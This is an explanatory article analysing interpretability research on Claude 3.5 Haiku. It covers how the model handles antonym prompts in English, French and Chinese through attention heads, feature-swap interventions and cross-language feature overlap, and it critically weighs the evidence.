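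Claude 3.5 Haiku has at least one head that reverses a relation, although the reversal affects where the head attends. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines a head that matches countries with cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities are slightly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key matrices transform them, the average is −0.47. The researchers tested the head on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, when one was actually elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. So a head's learned weights can turn a similarity into an opposition, but an opposite head would have to do this to the information it carries.

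The hypothesis also needs an explanation of when such heads become active. If they always inverted adjectives, the model would have trouble repeating the word "petit". Something in the prompt has to activate them, and the March graphs could not show what.

### The result for the French prompt

Kamath and colleagues applied the new method to the French antonym prompt and found that a limited set of heads carries the edges from "small" to "large". Two kinds of interaction between features stood out in these heads' scores, and the researchers conclude that the model mixes at least two mechanisms. For their tests, they chose "opposite" features on the query side, where the answer forms, and "adjective" features on the key side, where the information about "small" comes from.

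When the researchers inhibited the "opposite" features, the model became much less likely to predict "large" in French. It began to predict "petit" (small) and words that they class as its synonyms, such as "peu" (little) and "faible" (weak). Inhibiting the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

The "opposite" features therefore affect the answer through the attention calculation, as the March paper suggested. The "adjective" features may have a weaker effect because other features on "petit" also attract the same heads and remain when the "adjective" features are removed. In the invented example above, the score is 0.5 without the "adjective" feature and 0.2 without the "opposite" feature.

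The model's wrong answer to the French prompt also fits the idea that the affected heads normally turn "small" into "large". In the Aunt Sally experiment, the researchers reduced the key-side features for the name of an aunt or uncle, only in the calculation of attention scores, and the model predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". If the heads in the French prompt only carried the meaning "small" to the end, and a later component inverted it, a similar intervention might be expected to leave the model with no information about a particular size. But the model predicted words for "small", so the meaning of "petit" must still have reached the end of the prompt by some route that didn't invert it.

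This is still indirect evidence for opposite heads, because the intervention changes what the heads attend to, while the inversion would happen in what they write. A more direct test would put an unrelated adjective such as "hot" at the key and check whether the same heads write "cold". The researchers also scaled the "opposite" features to negative values, which goes further than removing them and may have effects that never occur in normal use.

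A limited collection of heads can still include many. For the Aunt Sally prompt, the researchers intervened on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. They suspect they needed so many because when one head stops attending, others in later layers compensate. When they froze the attention patterns of all the remaining heads, they could get the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many.

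### Whether English and Chinese use the same heads

Kamath and colleagues report this analysis only for French. Their study doesn't show that the same heads turn "small" into "large" in English and Chinese, so the claim that the three languages share this step is an inference from other results.

There are good reasons for this inference. A head has the same matrices in every language, so if the same "opposite" and "adjective" features are active on the English prompt, the weight linking them in a given head is also the same, apart from the effects of normalisation and word position. The March graphs show shared antonym and size features in all three languages, and when Lindsey and colleagues swapped the antonym features for synonym features, the answers changed in all three.

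But the inference depends on the SAE features being shared in the same way as the CLT features. Language-specific features could also add to the scores or subtract from them, and the other words in the Chinese prompt could compete more strongly for attention. Comparing head loadings across the three prompts would test this. The researchers made a similar comparison in another case study and found that heads that help the model check whether a banana is yellow also help it check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

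Some of the model's attention heads do work across languages. Luger and colleagues studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. They found that some accept a looser match, with certain heads matching a word to its translation and others to its antonym. They traced one looser head in detail, which matches rhyming sounds in poetry. Its flexibility was entirely in where it attended, and it then copied as usual. An antonym head that worked this way would match "small" with "large", so it is not evidence that heads turn one into the other.

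The same study gives a reason for caution about the name "opposite heads". Kamath and colleagues had identified a head that selects the answer to a multiple-choice question. When Luger and colleagues examined it on a broad range of text, none of the passages that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seemed to repeat relevant content from earlier in the text more generally. Another head had three unrelated functions, one of which was to link the two tokens of a year such as 1776. It attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986, a limit that QK attributions on individual examples hadn't revealed. The heads in the French prompt may likewise do something broader than finding opposites, or work for only some adjectives.

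## Interventions that swap the relation, the word and the language

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, so Claude 3.5 Haiku itself might produce "grand" in some other way. To check, Lindsey and colleagues altered features inside Claude and observed how its answers changed. They ran one experiment for each part of the antonym task: the operation, the operand and the language of the answer.

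If Claude handles the relation, the word and the language separately, and uses the same features for them in every language, it should be possible to replace one without changing the other two. Synonym features from an English prompt should then make Claude answer the French prompt with a French synonym of "petit". If French had its own process, those features would more likely do nothing or produce an English word.

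### Replacing one group of features with another

To make a swap, the researchers start with a second prompt that differs from the original in the part they want to replace. They compute a graph for the second prompt and find the supernode with the matching role. They then run the original prompt, suppress the old supernode, add the new one at the same position, and check Claude's most likely next token. They used the same procedure to replace Texas with California in the question about Dallas.

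Claude contains MLPs and attention heads but no CLT features, so the researchers make the change in the MLP outputs. To multiply the activation of a feature $s$ by a factor $M$, they add the difference to the output of the layers that the feature contributes to:

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M - 1)\, a_s\, W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$$

Here $y^{\ell}$ is the original MLP output at layer $\ell$, $a_s$ is the feature's natural activation and $W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is its decoder vector for that layer. A factor of 1 changes nothing, a factor of 0 removes the feature's contribution, and a negative factor pushes the model in the opposite direction. In an invented example, a factor of −5 changes an antonym feature's activation from 2.0 to −10.0, so the MLP output changes by −12.0 times the decoder vector. A new feature usually has no activation on the original prompt, so the researchers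 multiply its activation on the second prompt. If a synonym feature has an activation of 1.5 there, a strength of 6× adds 9.0 times its decoder vector.

Ameisen and colleagues add these vectors with a technique called constrained patching. They calculate the altered MLP outputs once, from an undisturbed run, and hold the MLPs at those values up to a chosen layer, the intervention layer. After that layer, the MLPs respond to the change. This avoids counting the same effect twice. If a feature contributes to layers 2 and 3, for example, some of what layer 3 does may be a response to layer 2, so adding the vectors at both layers while Claude runs normally could count that response twice.

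This makes some agreement with the graph automatic. Suppose the changed feature is in layer 1 and the intervention layer is layer 5. A feature in layer 3 will change by the direct effect that the graph predicts, because the graph and the intervention use the same vectors. Any further effect on the MLPs in layers 4 and 5 can't appear, because their outputs are fixed. Ameisen and colleagues say that direct effects are "nearly forced" to match the graph. The intervention therefore mainly tests whether a change in one feature carries through a second and a third to the answer. It may not, either because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm the effect or because the indirect link doesn't exist in Claude. This is one reason the researchers give the most weight to Claude's answers.

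The size of the effect also depends on the layer at which researchers intervene. In the acronym example from the 18-layer model, the features for "Analytics" work mainly through features in layer 13 and beyond. If the researchers hold the MLPs fixed past that point, those later features can't pass the change on, and the effect on the answer shrinks. Ameisen and colleagues say they typically try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a mechanism exists, but it means the reported effects are close to the best case.

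### The answers after each swap

In the table, the first strength is the factor for the old features and the second is the factor for the new ones.

| Swap | Where | Strengths | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | large | grand | Chinese for "big" |
| Operation: antonym to synonym | final quotation mark, middle layers | −5×, +6× | little | minuscule (tiny) | Chinese for "tiny" |
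| Operand: small to hot | the word "small", early layers | −0.5×, +1.5× | cold | froid (cold) | Chinese for "cold" |
| Language | final quotation mark, first few layers | −5×, +6× | Chinese for "big" | big | grand |

The new features for the first two swaps always came from English prompts. All nine interventions produced an answer of the expected kind. For two of the French answers, the next token is only the start of a word ("min" and "f"), and Lindsey and colleagues give the rest in brackets.

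### From an opposite to a synonym

To change the operation from antonym to synonym, the researchers used the prompt 'A synonym of "small" is "'. Its graph contains a group of synonym features at the same depth as the antonym features, and the researchers replaced the antonym features with this group at the final quotation mark.

Claude then gave a synonym in the language of each prompt: "little" in English and words for "tiny" in French and Chinese. Because these words weren't exact translations of each other, the features seem to supply a relation rather than force one particular translation, and Claude finds a word that fits the relation in the language of the sentence.

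The shared and language-specific "say large" features fell to between 0% and 20% of their original activation across the three languages. The features for the word "opposite", for "small" and for the quotation mark stayed at 100%, but the intervention could not have changed them, so this isn't evidence that it was precise. A language model passes information only from earlier positions to later ones and from earlier layers to later ones. The words "opposite" and "small" come before the final quotation mark, and the quotation-mark features are in earlier layers than the antonym features. The fall in "say large" is more informative, although some of it could be a direct effect that constrained patching guarantees.

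The researchers also varied the strength of the swap. The new answer overtook the old one at about 4× in all three languages. Below that, Claude still gave an opposite.

One weakness of this experiment is that the synonym prompt is also about "small". Some of the synonym features might carry information about small things as well as synonyms, and at six times their natural strength they could promote words such as "tiny" directly. The researchers' labels suggest otherwise, but synonym features from a prompt about "happy" or "fast" would have made a cleaner test.

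It is also unclear how the swap changes the answer. The antonym features are supposed to change where attention heads attend. But Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed in their interventions, and Lindsey and colleagues use the same technique but don't say whether they fixed the patterns here. If they did, the swap can't have redirected any heads, and the antonym features must also affect the answer by some other route, such as later MLPs. If attention patterns could change, the swap tests the attention step but doesn't isolate it from other routes. Kamath and colleagues later inhibited "opposite" features inside the attention calculation on the French prompt, which is better evidence for that step.

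### Why synonym features are not reversed antonym features

Lindsey and colleagues compare these groups to function vectors, which make a model perform a certain task when added to its activations. Since a synonym is roughly the reverse of an antonym, one might expect the two groups of vectors to point in opposite directions, which would make their inner products negative.

The researchers found that every synonym feature's encoder vector, the pattern that activates it, has a positive inner product with every antonym feature's encoder vector. Among the decoder vectors, which represent what the features add to the model, the lowest inner product is only slightly negative. So the two kinds of feature respond partly to the same thing, perhaps the need for a word related to another word.

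A simplified example shows why this matters for the swap. Let the first number in a vector represent "asks for a related word" and the second represent which relation it is:

- antonym: (3, 1)
- synonym: (3, −1)

Their inner product is 3 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 8, which is positive even though they disagree about the relation. If the researchers only suppressed the antonym vector, at −5×, the result would be (−15, −5). This favours synonyms but also reverses the part that says the sentence asks for a related word. With the synonym vector added at 6×, the result is

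$$-5 \times (3, 1) + 6 \times (3, -1) = (3, -11)$$

The common part is back at its natural value. The second number now points towards synonyms, but it is 11 times as large as in an ordinary synonym prompt, so even in this simple example the swap creates a state that the model would not reach by itself.

### From "small" to "hot"

To swap the operand, the researchers replaced "small" with "hot" in the English prompt and computed a new graph. Many features on each word seem to respond only to that word, so the researchers exchanged the features that most influenced the answer in each graph, which were the size features on "small" and similar heat features on "hot".

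Because of this choice, the experiment tests both the graph and the features. If the graph had ranked the features wrongly, exchanging the top ones might have had little effect. The exchange did have an effect, even though in French the features specific to the word "petit" presumably remained active. Claude's answer therefore seems to depend more on the shared meaning than on the particular word.

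When the researchers put the heat features on "petit", Claude answered "froid". This is stronger evidence than the synonym result, partly because the strengths are much closer to natural, at 1.5× for the heat features and −0.5× for the size features. The answer also differs from the concept the researchers put in. If the heat features had simply pushed Claude towards related words, it should have produced a word for "hot". To get "froid", Claude had to find the opposite and express it in French, so the later steps must have used the new features.

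The result also bears on the idea that some attention heads invert the meaning of what they carry. A head that had only memorised the pair "small" and "large" couldn't turn "hot" into "cold". But the researchers measured Claude's answer, not the output of individual heads, so different heads may handle the two adjectives.

The other features in the diagram behaved as expected if the operation and operand are separate. The groups for the word "opposite", the antonym relation and the quotation mark stayed between 99% and 110% of their original activation, while the "say large" groups fell to between 0% and 12%. The stability is stronger evidence of this separation than in the synonym experiment, because the antonym features come after "small" in the text and could have responded to the new word. They stayed active whether Claude was looking for the opposite of a size or of a temperature.

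### Changing the language of the answer

In the last swap, the researchers replaced the early features that track the language of the text, English with Chinese, Chinese with French, and French with English.

Each time, Claude gave the right answer in the new language. For example, it continued the French sentence with the English word "big". The swap may have needed a high strength partly because the new features had to outweigh the cues from the rest of the sentence, which was still in French.

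The separation was less clean than for the operand. In each of the three swaps, one group, presumably the one that says "large" in the original language, fell much further than the rest, to between 18% and 39% of its original activation. The other groups mostly stayed near or above 100%, but in one swap two fell to 65% and 76%. Two groups could not have changed, since the features for "opposite" and "small" again come earlier in the text. The language features therefore probably have some effect on the shared part of the process, but not enough to change the meaning of the answer.

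The researchers tested language swaps in three of the six possible directions, so that each language was the original once and the replacement once. Other researchers have tried such swaps in other models.

### Whether the strengths are too high

An activation of −5× never occurs in normal use, since a CLT feature's activation can't be negative, and 6× is far above what the synonym prompt produces. Claude's responses to such extreme values might reveal little about how it normally works.

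A forum post, *poking and editing the circuits*, shows this problem in a toy network. It tests several possible circuits by pushing a unit's values far outside their normal range. Most of the circuits pass, probably because extreme values drive the network's units to their limits, where all the circuits give similar results. The test then does little to distinguish a good explanation from a poor one. Claude is much larger and may not fail in the same way, but the example shows that a prediction can succeed under extreme conditions without being a good guide to ordinary ones.

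One of Anthropic's own interventions also gave a puzzling result. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced an answer ending in 2, from 6 + 6, but Claude answered 91. The researchers advise taking such results "with a grain of salt", and the same caution applies to interpreting "tiny" instead of "little".

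Ameisen and colleagues say they choose intervention strengths by trial and error. They suspect high strengths are necessary because an intervention captures only part of a mechanism, even when the graph describes that mechanism correctly. For example, a supernode may include only some of the features that serve the same function, and the intervention stops at a certain layer although the features also contribute to later ones. In the acronym example, one supernode contained a single feature and another contained six. Suppressing the single feature barely affected the answer at −1× but had a larger effect at −5×.

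This explanation can account for a crossover near 4×. Suppose the features in the synonym group supply a quarter of the signal for "synonym" in an ordinary prompt. The researchers would then have to multiply the group's activity by four to supply the full signal. Nobody has measured the share, so this shows only that a high intervention strength is compatible with an ordinary mechanism.

The comparison between languages tells us more about sharing than the strength itself. The synonym features came from an English prompt, so the English experiment serves as a control, and they needed about 4× in all three languages. If French and Chinese used different features for this relation, the English ones should have needed a higher strength there or failed altogether. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with other places, those that weren't US states needed stronger injections, and the researchers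 suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism. By that standard, the English synonym features fit the French and Chinese prompts about as well as the English one.

### How far a few prompts can go

The swaps use one sentence in three languages, one replacement adjective and one replacement relation. This shows that the features can work across languages, but not how often the swaps succeed. The same paper does report a success rate in its study of poems. The researchers injected features for "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. They also tried injecting at different positions, and it worked only on the line break where the planning features are active. For the language swaps, they report neither a random sample of prompts nor a comparison with other positions.

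The results of the swaps could also depend on the prompt's wording. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* finds that the circuit identified by another method, EAP-IG, shifts when researchers rephrase the prompts. Although EAP-IG differs from Anthropic's method, this finding is a reason to repeat the swaps with sentences such as "What is the reverse of small?"

Results may also differ between models. In *Steering off Course*, Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested function vectors and two other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, and found that results varied substantially. Since Lindsey and colleagues describe the antonym and synonym features as function vectors, a successful swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku is weak evidence that the same swap would work in another model.

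Antonyms and synonyms are also closely related tasks, judging by the inner products. Swapping "opposite" for "plural" or "past tense" would test whether the operation is generally a separate part of Claude's computation. Both concept swaps used English features in all three prompts, so they don't show whether synonym features from a Chinese prompt would work equally well in English.

### Steering an answer and normally producing it

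Synonym features can make Claude produce "minuscule" when strongly steered, but they may not be what normally makes it produce French synonyms. To show that they are, researchers need evidence that the features are active on ordinary text and that Claude's answer depends on them there.

The swaps provide some of this evidence. The antonym and size features are active on the unmodified prompts, and the graphs identified them as influential before the researchers intervened. But each swap suppresses one group of features while adding another, so it doesn't show how much each change contributes to the result. Adding features can change an answer even if the suppressed ones had little effect on it. The inhibition experiment by Kamath and colleagues helps because it changed the French answer without adding any features, though it used a different set of features.

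The synonym group overturns Claude's choice of an opposite only at around 4× its natural strength, so something else in the model must still favour the antonym. This could be features outside the supernode, computation in the error nodes or contributions after the intervention layer, and some of it could be language-specific. The swaps show that the shared features have the same kind of effect in three languages, but they don't measure how much of the normal computation those features account for.

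The swaps also can't show whether all the processing after the shared features is shared. French and Chinese could each have their own components that read the same features and turn "opposite" and "hot" into an answer. The English heat features would then still produce "froid" in French. The multilingual "say large" features make this less likely, because they are shared at a later stage.

Features may not be the best units for locating something like "the relation" in a model. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark, tests how well interpretability methods locate such variables. SAE features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of a model's activations, and distributed alignment search, a supervised method, did best. This result concerns SAEs and may not apply to hand-picked groups of CLT features. A useful check would be to locate the relation in French and Chinese with a supervised method and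 see whether it lies along the same directions as the antonym features from English.

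## How much features overlap across languages, by layer and by model

The graphs and swaps come from a few short prompts that the researchers chose. To estimate how common shared features are in ordinary text, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku whole paragraphs and their translations, and counted the features active in both. They did the same with a smaller model. Anthropic's claim that sharing between languages increases with model size appears to be based on this comparison.

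Unlike the antonym study, this experiment didn't require researchers to label features, group them by hand or prune a graph, so their expectations had less influence on the result. But the experiment only measures which features are active, not what they do.

### Counting the features two texts share

The paragraphs covered a wide range of topics, and Claude translated them into French and Chinese. For each version, the researchers listed every feature that was active anywhere in the text, even on a single token. They then compared the versions in pairs (English–French, English–Chinese and French–Chinese), one layer at a time, using intersection over union:

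$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

$A$ is the set of features active in one text, and $B$ is the set active in the other. The numerator is the number of features active in both texts, and the denominator is the number active in at least one.

Suppose an English paragraph activates 400 features in one layer and its French translation activates 500, with 300 in common. The number active in either text is 400 + 500 − 300 = 600, so the overlap is 300/600 = 0.5. As a baseline, the researchers also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. If a French paragraph on another subject also activates 500 features but shares only 150 with the English one, the overlap is 150/750 = 0.2. The difference of 0.3 would suggest that the model represents some of the content the same way in both languages.

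The example uses plausible numbers. In the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model, an average of 88 features are active on each token. These are spread over 17 layers because the model's first layer has no MLP. That is about five per layer, so a 100-token paragraph can activate at most about 500 different features in an average layer.

Intersection over union can make sharing look smaller than it is. If two texts activate 650 features each and have 300 in common, the overlap is 0.3, although 46% of each text's features are also active in the other. The maximum possible overlap also depends on the relative size of the two sets. If a Chinese paragraph activates 800 features and the English version 400, the overlap can't exceed 0.5, even if every feature active in the English text is also active in the Chinese one.

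Even within one language, the overlap would probably stay well below 1, because two English paraphrases of the same paragraph contain different words and so activate some different features. The overlap between paraphrases would provide a same-language baseline for translations, but Lindsey and colleagues compare translations only with unrelated paragraphs.

### What the baseline controls for

Any two texts will have some active features in common by chance. Suppose each feature is active in a text with probability $p$, independently of the others and of the other text. It is active in both texts with probability $p^2$ and in at least one with probability $2p - p^2$, so the expected overlap is about

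$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}$$

When $p$ is 0.1, this gives 0.05. When $p$ is 0.5, it gives 0.33.

Counting a feature as active if it activates on any token in a paragraph increases $p$, because each token gives it another chance to activate. If each feature in a group is active on a random 1% of tokens, it has a 10% chance of being active at least once in a 10-token text and a 63% chance in a 100-token text. The group's expected overlap between two unrelated texts therefore rises from 0.05 when each has 10 tokens to 0.46 when each has 100.

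Most CLT features are much rarer than this. In the CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 235 of 30 million features are active on an average token, so the average feature is active on roughly one token in 130,000. Chance overlap must therefore come mostly from the minority of features that are active often, such as those for common punctuation. Because of this, measuring the baseline on real text is better than calculating it from an average.

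Jermyn and Gurnee, who both worked on the original paper, returned to the experiment in *Features & In-context learning* and found that the overlap increases with the length of the text samples. They present this as an informal, preliminary result. One explanation they suggest is that spurious activations dominate the score.

If that is right, the overlap between unrelated paragraphs should also rise with length, and the gap between translations and this baseline shouldn't widen much. If the gap does widen, longer passages may instead help the model represent the content more fully. Either way, an overlap figure is hard to interpret without knowing how long the texts are.

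The raw overlap could be higher or lower than the true amount of sharing, because feature splitting hides some of the sharing and spurious activations add false matches. The measured generalisation may therefore not be a lower bound.

The baseline controls for features that are active in almost any text. It also controls for length, if the unrelated paragraphs are about as long as the translations, and for features that respond to the languages themselves. For example, a feature that is active on any text that isn't in English would add to the French–Chinese overlap whether or not the paragraphs were related.

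The baseline of unrelated paragraphs doesn't account for names and numbers that stay the same in translation. A paragraph about Einstein's work in 1905 will contain "Einstein" and "1905" in both English and French, and the date may well appear in the same digits in Chinese. Features for those tokens count as shared even though the model doesn't need a common concept to recognise them. An unrelated paragraph would usually lack them, so they widen the gap between translations and the baseline.

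The baseline is also a weak test of how much detail the languages share. A paragraph about how volcanoes form and its French translation might share only general geology features and still overlap more than a volcano paragraph and a tax law paragraph would. Comparing the English paragraph with a different French paragraph about volcanoes would show whether the shared features represent the paragraph's specific content or just its topic.

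Claude may also have made the versions more alike by following the structure of the originals more closely than a human translator would. If the originals were in English, as the description suggests, the French–Chinese comparison is between two translations of the same text. Repeating the experiment with human translations would be a simple check.

Finally, the measure ignores where and how strongly a feature is active. A feature counts as shared even if it is strongly active on the first sentence in English and barely active on an unrelated word at the end of the French version. Since weak activations are often polysemantic, some of these matches probably don't reflect a shared meaning. A stricter count could require a minimum activation or compare aligned sentences instead of whole paragraphs.

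### Where in the model the overlap is highest

Lindsey and colleagues found that features at the beginning and end of both models are highly language-specific, while those in the middle are more often shared. They plot the overlap against depth for each language pair, on a scale that appears to run to about 0.3. If so, and if a text and its translation activate similar numbers of features, fewer than half of the features active in one are likely to be active in the other, even in the layers with the most sharing.

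The antonym graphs have the same general shape, but their layout doesn't follow the model's layers, so they can't show whether sharing is concentrated in the middle layers. The overlap measurement can, and it uses text that the researchers hadn't selected for its readable graph.

One would expect this profile if features near the input and output mostly concern particular tokens. A French paragraph and its Chinese translation share few tokens, and the model predicts each next token in the language of the text. In its middle layers, the model is freest to represent the content without the words.

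However, the CLT may exaggerate the drop in overlap towards the end. It collapses chains of repeated features, so a concept that the model carries through many layers may have features only in an early one. The concept might still be available near the output without adding to the overlap measured there. So the low overlap in the last layers shows only that the features that start there are mostly language-specific.

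If the model processed each language separately, translations would have overlapped no more than unrelated paragraphs did, except on names and other tokens they share. The measured overlap is evidence against complete separation, and it covers many topics, whereas the graphs covered only a few examples.

Overlap alone can't show whether the shared features represent English concepts or favour no language. If the model converted French and Chinese text into English concepts before processing it, translations would activate the same features in the middle layers, just as they would if the features were language-neutral.

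### The comparison with a smaller model

The smaller model is almost certainly the 18-layer research model on which Anthropic developed circuit tracing. The researchers' chart labels it "18L", Ameisen and colleagues' name for that model. Both papers thank the teams who trained the 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and describe these two models as the targets of the research.

It is less clear which CLT they used for it. Ameisen and colleagues trained several for the 18-layer model, with between 300,000 and 10 million features. The largest would be the natural choice, since Lindsey and colleagues used the largest CLT for Haiku, but this is a guess. Even the two largest differ in several ways:

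| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest CLT | 30 million | 10 million |
| Tokens used to train it | about 16 billion | about 3 billion |
| Type of text used to train it | pretraining and fine-tuning data | pretraining data only |
| Features active per token | 235 | 88 |
| Reconstruction error | 21.7% | about 11.5% |

The 18-layer model went through only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. It did not go through fine-tuning, the later stage that shapes a model into an assistant.

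Haiku's features overlapped more across languages than the smaller model's, most clearly for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. Both models had more overlap for English–French than for the other two pairs, and the gap between the models was smaller there.

Lindsey and colleagues describe the language pairs with the clearest gain as not sharing an alphabet, and elsewhere as more linguistically distant. Their experiment can't separate these two descriptions, because Chinese differs from English and French in both script and ancestry. Testing Vietnamese and Serbian could help. If overlap depends mainly on script, Vietnamese, which uses the Latin alphabet but isn't related to English, should overlap with English more than its ancestry would suggest. The Latin and Cyrillic versions of a Serbian text should also overlap less than expected for a single language.

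The gain for Chinese is the most interesting part of the comparison because similar spelling can't explain it. English and French have many similar words, such as "nation" and "important", so some of their overlap may come from spelling. But a feature that responds to both "small" and "小" has to connect two words that look nothing alike. A model with more of these features has probably learned more about what the words mean.

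The smaller model shares less across languages, although one might expect it to share more because it has less room to store a separate version of each concept for every language. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that general representations are linked to a model's capabilities. On this view, a model has to be fairly capable to discover that texts in different scripts describe the same thing. Ameisen and colleagues observed that Haiku's features often represent richer abstractions than those of the 18-layer model. This observation fits the interpretation, but it comes from inspecting features rather than from a measurement.

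### What "more than twice" could mean

The research paper describes the difference between the models only in words and a chart. Anthropic's announcement states that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion of its features between languages" compared with a smaller model, but doesn't define this proportion.

The overlap is measured as a fraction of the features active in two particular texts, not of all 30 million features in the CLT. The experiment couldn't easily measure what share of all 30 million respond to more than one language, because any collection of paragraphs activates only some of them.

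The figure more likely refers to the overlap itself, perhaps at its peak in the middle layers or as an average over layers. It could also refer to the overlap above the baseline. These choices can give very different ratios, even with the same underlying data. In the invented figures below, Haiku has an overlap of 0.30 and the smaller model 0.15:

| Quantity compared | Haiku | Smaller model | Ratio |
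|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| Share of each text's features also active in the other | 46% | 26% | 1.8 |
| Overlap minus a baseline of 0.10 for both | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.0 |
| Overlap minus baselines of 0.16 and 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.4 |

The second row assumes that the two texts activate equal numbers of features. The last two rows show that subtracting a baseline can increase or reduce the ratio. Each model has its own baseline in the experiment, and these need not be equal. Haiku's CLT has more features active per token, which could raise its baseline, although Haiku may also have more layers to spread them over.

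The ratio must also vary by language pair. English and French overlap more in both models, and the gap between the models is smaller, so the ratio for that pair must be lower than for the pairs with Chinese. If "more than twice" refers to raw overlap, it probably describes one or both of the Chinese pairs, or an average that includes them.

The announcement also uses the number to support the broader claim that "shared circuitry" increases with model scale. The experiment measures only which features are active, but a circuit also includes the connections between features. The researchers traced the antonym circuits in Haiku but don't report tracing them in the 18-layer model, so they don't compare the two models' circuits.

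### Whether scale explains the difference

Two models are too few to show whether sharing rises steadily with size, levels off or depends mainly on something else. Haiku and the 18-layer model also differ in more than size. Haiku has been fine-tuned, and the two may have been trained on different amounts of French and Chinese text.

Another possible explanation for the smaller model's lower overlap is that it is worse at Chinese. If it understands little of a Chinese paragraph, it will have few features for the content that could overlap with those for the English version. Size may still be the underlying cause, if larger models learn Chinese better, but then a small model trained on more Chinese might show just as much overlap. Researchers could test this by comparing the models only on passages that both predict well in both languages.

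The two models' CLTs also differ, which could bias the result in either direction. Features seem to become narrower as a CLT grows, so a large CLT might have separate features for "small" in English and in French where a smaller one has a single feature for both. Haiku's CLT is at least three times the size of the other model's, so this effect should reduce its measured overlap. Haiku would then share even more features across languages than the measurement suggests.

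On the other hand, Haiku's CLT has a higher reconstruction error than the 18-layer model's, so it misses more of what its model does. If CLTs learn shared features more reliably than language-specific ones, much of what Haiku's CLT misses would be language-specific processing, which the overlap doesn't count. This could make Haiku's overlap too high compared with the 18-layer model's.

Ameisen and colleagues also kept the sparsity penalty constant across the 18-layer model's CLTs but increased it with CLT size for Haiku. The penalty limits how many features are active, so a weaker one may add weak and spurious matches. Even two CLTs trained on the same model in the same way could give somewhat different overlaps.

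Anthropic could check some of this with existing CLTs, since Ameisen and colleagues trained them for both models in a range of sizes, starting at 300,000 features. If Haiku still had more overlap by a similar margin at every comparable size, CLT size would be an unlikely explanation. Testing the effect of model size itself would require several models of different sizes with the same training data and type of CLT. Other researchers have since trained models specifically to study how languages come to share features.

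The evidence so far suggests that Haiku's CLT features overlap more across languages than the 18-layer model's do, especially when one language is Chinese. It isn't enough to show that making a model larger increases sharing, or that each increase in size would have a similar effect.

### Features that are active but not used

Even if measured perfectly, overlap would show only that the same features are active in both languages, not that the model relies on them. On the antonym prompts, 20 of the 27 features labelled multilingual were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in every pruned graph.

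One way to measure common use would be to weight each feature by its influence on the model's predictions. The overlap could then be the sum of the smaller of each feature's two weights, divided by the sum of the larger:

$$\frac{\sum_i \min(u_i, v_i)}{\sum_i \max(u_i, v_i)}$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the influence of feature $i$ on the predictions for the two texts. When every weight is 0 or 1, this equals intersection over union.

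Suppose four features are active across an English text and its French translation. One has an influence of 8 in English and 6 in French, and another has an influence of 1 in both. The third is active only in English, with an influence of 5, and the fourth only in French, with an influence of 7. Ordinary intersection over union gives 2/4 = 0.5. The weighted version gives (6 + 1)/(8 + 1 + 5 + 7) = 0.33, which is lower because the language-specific features have much of the influence.

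Attribution graphs estimate how much features influence the output, but each graph explains a single output token, so a paragraph would need many of them. A test that needs less computation would be to suppress the features that a paragraph and its translation share and measure how much worse the model's predictions become in each language. Suppressing an equal number of language-specific features with similar activations would provide a comparison. If suppressing the shared features worsened predictions more in both languages, that would be evidence that the model uses the features counted in the overlap.

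## Whether English is the default inside Claude

The features that Claude shares between languages could still be essentially English, a question that measuring overlap can't settle. Researchers were already debating it in other models before the Claude study, and they had taken three positions:

- Models work in a space common to all languages.
- Models work in English and translate the result into the language of the answer.
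- Models work in a common space, but it lies closer to English than to other languages.

If a model works internally in English, its Estonian answers could carry over English metaphors and assumptions, even when the grammar is perfect.

### Reading the middle layers

Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, a technique that reads a model's intermediate state as if it were the final one. A transformer normally computes token scores only from its last residual stream, which it multiplies by a matrix called the unembedding. But the residual stream has the same size at every layer, so researchers can apply this matrix early. Leaving out normalisation, the probability of token $t$ at layer $\ell$ is

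$$P_{\ell}(t) = \text{softmax}\left(U h^{\ell}\right)_t$$

where $h^{\ell}$ is the residual stream, $U$ is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result shows which word the model would favour if it stopped at that layer.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the lens to Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. The training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. The researchers needed prompts with one obvious next word that clearly belonged to one language, so they chose 139 single-token Chinese words with single-token English equivalents. In one task, the prompt gave four example translations, and the model had to translate a fifth word, such as the French "fleur" (flower), into Chinese. In two others, the model had to repeat a Chinese word or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence.

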